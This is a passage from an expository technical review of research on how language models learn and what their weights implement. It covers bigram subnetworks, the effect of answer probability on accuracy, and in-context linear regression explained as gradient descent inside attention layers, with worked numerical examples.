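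Ku and colleagues report another test, in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple cipher. Using the same decoding rule, it got 51% right when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. For two possible answers $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$,

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y' \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x \mid y')} \cdot \frac{P(y)}{P(y')}$$

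Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the correct sentence $y$ by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence $y'$ is 100 times as common. Overall, the model then favours $y'$ by 5 to 1. If the decoding were perfect, it would favour $y$ by an infinite ratio and the frequencies wouldn't matter. So a model can have learned something about the cipher and still do badly on rare answers.

Better reasoning should therefore reduce the effect but may not remove it. In *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1, a model trained specifically to reason. o1 did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests but showed the same qualitative patterns. They point out that its training probably still included next-word prediction. Since o1 dates from 2024, these results don't show how large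 the effect is in current models.

The experiments vary the test questions with the weights fixed. They show that accuracy depends on the probability of the answer, but the link to training is an inference. The inference is fairly strong because McCoy and colleagues derived the pattern from the training objective before testing for it. A controlled comparison would need two models trained on texts that differ in which answers are common.

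### A simple statistic in the weights

A bigram model predicts the next word from the current one alone, using how often each word follows it in the training text. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for sets of weights that make these predictions when the other weights are set to zero. They left the embeddings, output matrix and layer normalisation in place.

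They left the trained weights unchanged and learned a mask $M$ that keeps some and removes the rest, by minimising

$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\, P_M\big) + \lambda \frac{\|M\|_1}{|M|}$$

where $P_M$ is the masked model's prediction. The first term rewards a match with the bigram probabilities, and the second rewards removing weights.

Around ten million weights were enough to approximate a bigram model's predictions in every model, whatever its size. In Pythia 1B, the negative log probabilities from a subnetwork with 0.17% of the eligible weights had a correlation of 0.96 with those from a bigram model, compared with 0.63 for the full model. The first MLP layer held more of the selected weights than any other layer. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that MLP layers tend to store generic associations between words. However, by the end of training, about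 18% of the selected weights in Pythia 1B were in attention layers.

Learning a mask is a kind of training, so it could create a bigram predictor that the original model doesn't use. Chang and Bergen found such subnetworks even in randomly initialised models, especially after inserting trained embeddings and output matrices, and these too were concentrated in the first MLP layer. The location alone therefore doesn't show what training put there. Removing the subnetwork from a trained model severely damaged its predictions, which is better evidence that the model uses it. The subnetworks also matched bigram probabilities more closely in trained models than in random ones.

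### What pretraining adds

Pretraining could also change which functions a Transformer can learn. Jobanputra and colleagues tested this in *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, using retrieval and copying tasks. Pretrained models were better at retrieving the token after a given token than the one before it. Further training on the task removed this difference where Huang and colleagues' theory guarantees generalisation to longer inputs. Pretraining did not remove the limits on length generalisation that the theory predicts for other tasks. Poor performance from prompting alone may therefore reflect the pretraining text, and doesn't show that the architecture can't learn the task.

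Saved copies of a model from different stages of training show when an ability develops. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The neurons that formed the final bag of heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, the final neurons already present accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance. Disabling the 25 most relevant heuristic neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. In the grokking experiment on modular addition, by contrast, a general algorithm replaced memorised answers. Pythia could still have had an earlier method that disappeared before step 23,000.

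In Pythia 1B, the full model most resembled a bigram model early in training, then diverged from it. The bigram subnetwork kept improving for over two thousand more steps, until about step 4,000. Later subnetworks of the same size matched the bigram probabilities less well. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly reused the subnetwork's weights for more complex predictions.

### Causal models and training

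These histories are relevant to Dutta's third problem, although his phrase "causal models embedded in training" is ambiguous. It could mean a formal account of how training data cause a network to develop a particular mechanism. Causal abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues formally define it, compares an algorithm with a network whose weights are already fixed. Researchers can use it to test whether Pythia uses a proposed method of addition at step 23,000 and again at step 143,000, but it has no variable for the training text between those steps.

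A theory of that kind would have to predict what happens when the training text changes. Im and colleagues' formula does this for the first few steps of training, when the output matrix is close to a table of bigram frequencies. Li and colleagues changed which algorithm a model used to track shuffles by first training it on a different task. The corresponding experiment for addition in a large language model would be to remove some sums from the training text, train again, and check whether particular lookup features fail to form.

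## One task followed through all four questions: linear regression from examples in the prompt

Linear regression from examples in the prompt is one of the few tasks that researchers have studied from all four sides. They have constructed weights that solve it, proved that training can find such weights, varied the training data, and compared trained weights with a proposed algorithm. The prompt is a list of solved examples followed by a query:

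$$(x_1, y_1),\ \dots,\ (x_N, y_N),\ x_q \qquad \text{with} \qquad y_i = w \cdot x_i$$

Each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. The vector $w$ is hidden and changes from prompt to prompt, and the network has to predict $w \cdot x_q$. In one dimension, if the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3, the correct answer is 6, because the hidden slope is 2. The network's weights don't change while it processes the prompt, so it has to do any fitting in the forward pass.

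In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer Transformer on 32 million such prompts in 20 dimensions, drawing a new $w$ for each. They compared it with least squares, which picks the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Without noise, least squares recovers $w$ exactly from 20 examples. The Transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

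The network also behaved like least squares on some prompts outside its training distribution. When Garg and colleagues added noise to the labels, its error rose and fell with the number of examples much as the error of least squares does. But when the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others, the network matched least squares only for the first ten examples and then stopped improving. It had therefore learned a function that is close to least squares on familiar inputs but differs from it on some others.

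### One gradient step in one attention layer

Solving least squares exactly requires inverting a matrix, which attention has no obvious way to do. Gradient descent gets to the same answer in small steps. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer can take one of these steps. The step happens inside the forward pass and adjusts an implicit estimate of $w$, while ordinary training adjusts the Transformer's own weights.

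The loss on the examples is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

Starting from $w = 0$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives a new estimate, and the estimate gives a prediction:

$$w_1 = -\eta \nabla L(0) = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \hat y = w_1 \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

The last expression has the form of a linear attention head, which omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. Suppose each example token holds a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ and the query token holds $(x_q, 0)$. If the query and key matrices select the $x$ part, the score is $x_i \cdot x_q$. If the value matrix selects the $y$ part and the output matrix multiplies by $\eta/N$, the head returns $\hat y$.

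For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and $\eta = 0.1$,

$$\hat y = \frac{0.1}{2}\big(2 \cdot (1 \cdot 3) + 4 \cdot (2 \cdot 3)\big) = 0.05 \cdot 30 = 1.5$$

The true answer is 6, so one step goes only a quarter of the way. A second layer can take another step if it has the remaining errors. The first layer can supply them because the same head also runs at the example tokens, where it computes the new predictions for the examples, 0.5 and 1, and subtracts them from the labels. The second layer then uses the differences, 1.5 and 3, as its labels and adds 1.125 to the answer.

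| Layers | Implicit slope | Prediction for 3 | Remaining labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5, 3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.63 | 1.13, 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 4.58 | 0.47, 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 5.66 | 0.11, 0.23 |

A bigger learning rate would be faster. With $\eta = 0.4$, one layer gives exactly 6. But $\eta$ is part of the trained weights, and the best value depends on the examples. If the examples were (2, 4) and (4, 8), which lie on the same line, the layer with $\eta = 0.4$ would output 24 instead of 6.

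The construction also needs each $x$ and its $y$ in the same token, whereas Garg and colleagues gave them to the network as separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that an extra attention layer can merge them by copying, much as the first head in an induction circuit copies the previous token. When they trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, it matched one gradient step rather than two, which suggests that it used its first layer to merge them. The construction also differs from Garg and colleagues' setup in letting every example attend to every other, which a causal mask forbids.

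The construction makes gradient descent available to training, but it doesn't show that a trained Transformer uses it.

### What training finds in linear attention

For a single layer of linear attention, theorists have proved that training finds the gradient step. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, analyse gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exact average loss. They prove that it reaches a global minimum, where the network's prediction is

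$$\hat y = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1}\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\text{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt, $M$ the number in the test prompt, and $\Lambda$ the covariance matrix of the inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, $\Gamma^{-1}$ reduces to a single number, the learning rate $1/(1 + (d+1)/N)$. If the variances differ, the network takes a preconditioned gradient step, which goes further in directions where the inputs vary less.

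Two other papers identified the same minimum by studying the shape of the loss. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that the preconditioned step is a global minimum. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves, for its choice of data, that every global minimum implements one gradient step.

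Here the limits on expressivity largely determine what training finds, because a single linear-attention layer can do little better than one step of gradient descent. Because of the same limits, the theorem can't explain Garg and colleagues' results. For 20 dimensions and 40 examples, the formula gives a learning rate of 0.66 and an error of 0.34 on their scale. Their 12-layer Transformer's error was more than 500 times smaller. More examples at test time wouldn't close the gap, since the predictions of a one-layer network trained on 40 examples would be only 66% of the correct value even with an endless prompt.

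Unlike least squares, the one-layer solution also fails when the inputs change in size. Zhang and colleagues show that multiplying every example input by $c$ makes the prediction $c^2$ times the right answer, because the labels scale by $c$ too. In the earlier example, doubling the inputs turned a correct 6 into 24.

Training on prompts with varied inputs doesn't fix the problem. When each prompt had its own random variances, drawn from an exponential distribution, the layer's average prediction on long prompts was a third of the right answer. A larger network with the GPT-2 architecture did better after this training, but it was still less accurate than least squares when the test variances were nine times as large.

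The convergence theorem assumes that training starts from weights that already have zeros where the solution has them, and it doesn't extend to deeper networks. For several layers, Ahn and colleagues prove only that some sets of weights that make each layer take one preconditioned step are critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. A critical point need not be a minimum, and they show that the loss can have several. Their three-layer networks ended up near these points, with a loss close to zero, though no theorem guarantees this.

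Softmax causes a different problem. When the scores $s_i$ are small, it gives example $i$ a weight of roughly $(1 + s_i)/N$, so the head returns the gradient step plus the average label, which is unwanted. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head did worse than one gradient step. Subtracting the output of one head from that of another with different scores can cancel the average label. Ahn and colleagues have a one-layer result for attention with ReLU in place of softmax, but not for softmax attention.

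### Few tasks and many tasks

These theorems assume that every training prompt has a new $w$. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew a fixed set of vectors, each counted as one task, and reused them throughout training. Their main experiments used eight dimensions, up to 16 examples per prompt, label noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and an eight-layer Transformer.

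Two ideal predictors bracket what such a network might learn. The memorising predictor assumes that $w$ must be one of the training vectors $w^{(i)}$, and averages them according to their total squared errors $E_i$ on the examples. Ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks its estimate to allow for noise, is the best predictor if $w$ can be any vector drawn from a standard Gaussian:

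$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Suppose the examples are again (1, 2) and (2, 4), and training included only the slopes 1 and 4. The squared errors of these slopes on the examples total 5 and 20, so the memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on the slope 1 and answers 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of $10/5.25 = 1.90$ and answers 5.7.

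With up to about 64 tasks, the trained network matched the memorising predictor, doing as well as possible on the training tasks but badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768) because the effect of extra training reverses there. Below the threshold, training on more prompts per task made the network more like the memorising predictor. Above it, the same change made the network more like ridge regression, which can solve new tasks, even though the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss.

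The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. It fell to between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks in a smaller network with four layers, and stronger weight decay also lowered it. It roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, which is slower than the exponential growth in the number of vectors needed to cover the space of tasks.

It is hard to say whether a network above the threshold can't represent the memorising predictor or whether training doesn't find it. Storing 32,768 tasks takes 262,144 numbers, and an eight-layer network of this width has about 1.6 million weights. But the network would also have to compare the examples with every stored task, which might be too much for eight layers. Capacity seems to matter, because extra width or depth raised the smaller network's threshold, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because extra width had no effect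 on the larger network's threshold. A single linear-attention layer can't represent the memorising predictor, because it can't compute the exponential weights that the predictor needs.

### Strategies that compete during training

The function a network learns also depends on how long it trains. Park, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), using Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They trained two-layer Transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains.

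A weighted mixture of four strategies matched the trained networks' predictions almost exactly. Two of the strategies find the training chains that best fit the sequence, and the other two estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone. Within each pair, one strategy counts single symbols and the other counts pairs of neighbouring symbols. A network trained on 128 chains became good at unfamiliar chains after about 600 steps and then got worse at them, while it stayed good at the chains from training. Park and colleagues attribute this to a switch from estimating probabilities to retrieving known chains.

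A similar change occurs in regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared networks at many stages of training with a memorising and a generalising predictor on three kinds of task, including linear regression. With a moderate number of training tasks, the networks first resembled the generalising predictor and later the memorising one.

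Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task. A learner that favours simple solutions will therefore start with the generalising predictor and switch to the memorising one once it has seen enough data for the better fit to outweigh the extra complexity. The formula from singular learning theory describes the same kind of trade-off. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's output as an average of the two predictors, weighted by how strongly such a learner would favour each. With three fitted parameters, their model closely predicted the networks' outputs, including in conditions they hadn't used to fit it.

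Wurgaft and colleagues also find that the time until memorisation takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, so some networks above Raventós and colleagues' threshold might have memorised their tasks after much longer training. Raventós and colleagues did train their smaller network four times as long, for two million steps, and the threshold didn't move. This makes undertraining a less likely explanation for the threshold, though no finite run can rule it out.

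### Whether trained networks run gradient descent

The evidence for gradient descent is strongest in the simplest network. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention and compared its weights with those of their construction for a gradient step. The two sets of weights matched after a correction for scale, which doesn't affect the output. Averaging them gave a network with the same loss. The trained layer and the gradient step also failed in the same way on inputs of a size not seen in training. We would expect these results from the theorems about the global minimum, so here the answers about expressivity and learnability nearly settle the question of implementation.

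With more layers, plain gradient descent no longer fits. Trained networks with two or five linear-attention layers did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant called GD++, which also changes the inputs at each layer:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j$$

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose the variances in two directions are 1 and 0.1, and $\gamma$ shrinks the first direction by half. The variances become 0.25 and 0.09, so their ratio falls from 10 to less than 3, and one learning rate then suits both directions much better. For five layers with separate weights, GD++ needed ten fitted parameters, and the simple scale correction no longer kept the loss from rising when the trained and constructed weights were averaged. The evidence for these deeper networks therefore comes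 more from their predictions than from their weights.

A rival account is that Transformers use a higher-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. Newton's method does this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, and for squared error it finds the least-squares solution in one step. Computing the inverse takes additional steps, but an iterative version can still be much faster than gradient descent. In the one-dimensional example, each gradient step multiplies the error by 0.75, so 24% of it remains after five steps. An iterative Newton method that begins with the same step then squares the remaining fraction at each later step, which leaves 1% after five steps.

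Final accuracy can't distinguish these accounts, because both methods approach the least-squares solution. Even when there are too few examples to determine $w$, gradient descent started from zero approaches the smallest $w$ that fits them, which is the solution Garg and colleagues' network approximated. A better test is how fast the error shrinks from layer to layer.

The two accounts also overlap. The matrix $XX^\top$ in GD++ is, up to a constant factor, the curvature of the squared error, so GD++ already uses higher-order information from the prompt. The preconditioned steps in Ahn and colleagues' three-layer networks also resemble Newton's method, but they use the average covariance of the training inputs, which is fixed in the weights. When the inputs had unequal variances, the trained matrices moved towards the inverse of that covariance and stayed far from those of plain gradient descent.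 For linear attention, the evidence favours gradient steps with some correction for curvature.

The evidence is much weaker for standard Transformers. With softmax and layer normalisation, von Oswald and colleagues needed small changes to the architecture, and the match with their construction was worse than for linear attention. They also left noisy labels to future work, so they didn't test the setting in which Raventós and colleagues found ridge regression.

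Whether any of these accounts can apply depends on the training data. A network trained on 64 tasks behaves as if it had stored the 64 vectors, which gradient descent on the examples in a prompt could not supply. Above the threshold, gradient steps become a plausible explanation, but so does any other method that approximates ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues compared only predictions, and Wurgaft and colleagues' model of the competing strategies doesn't use the network's weights.
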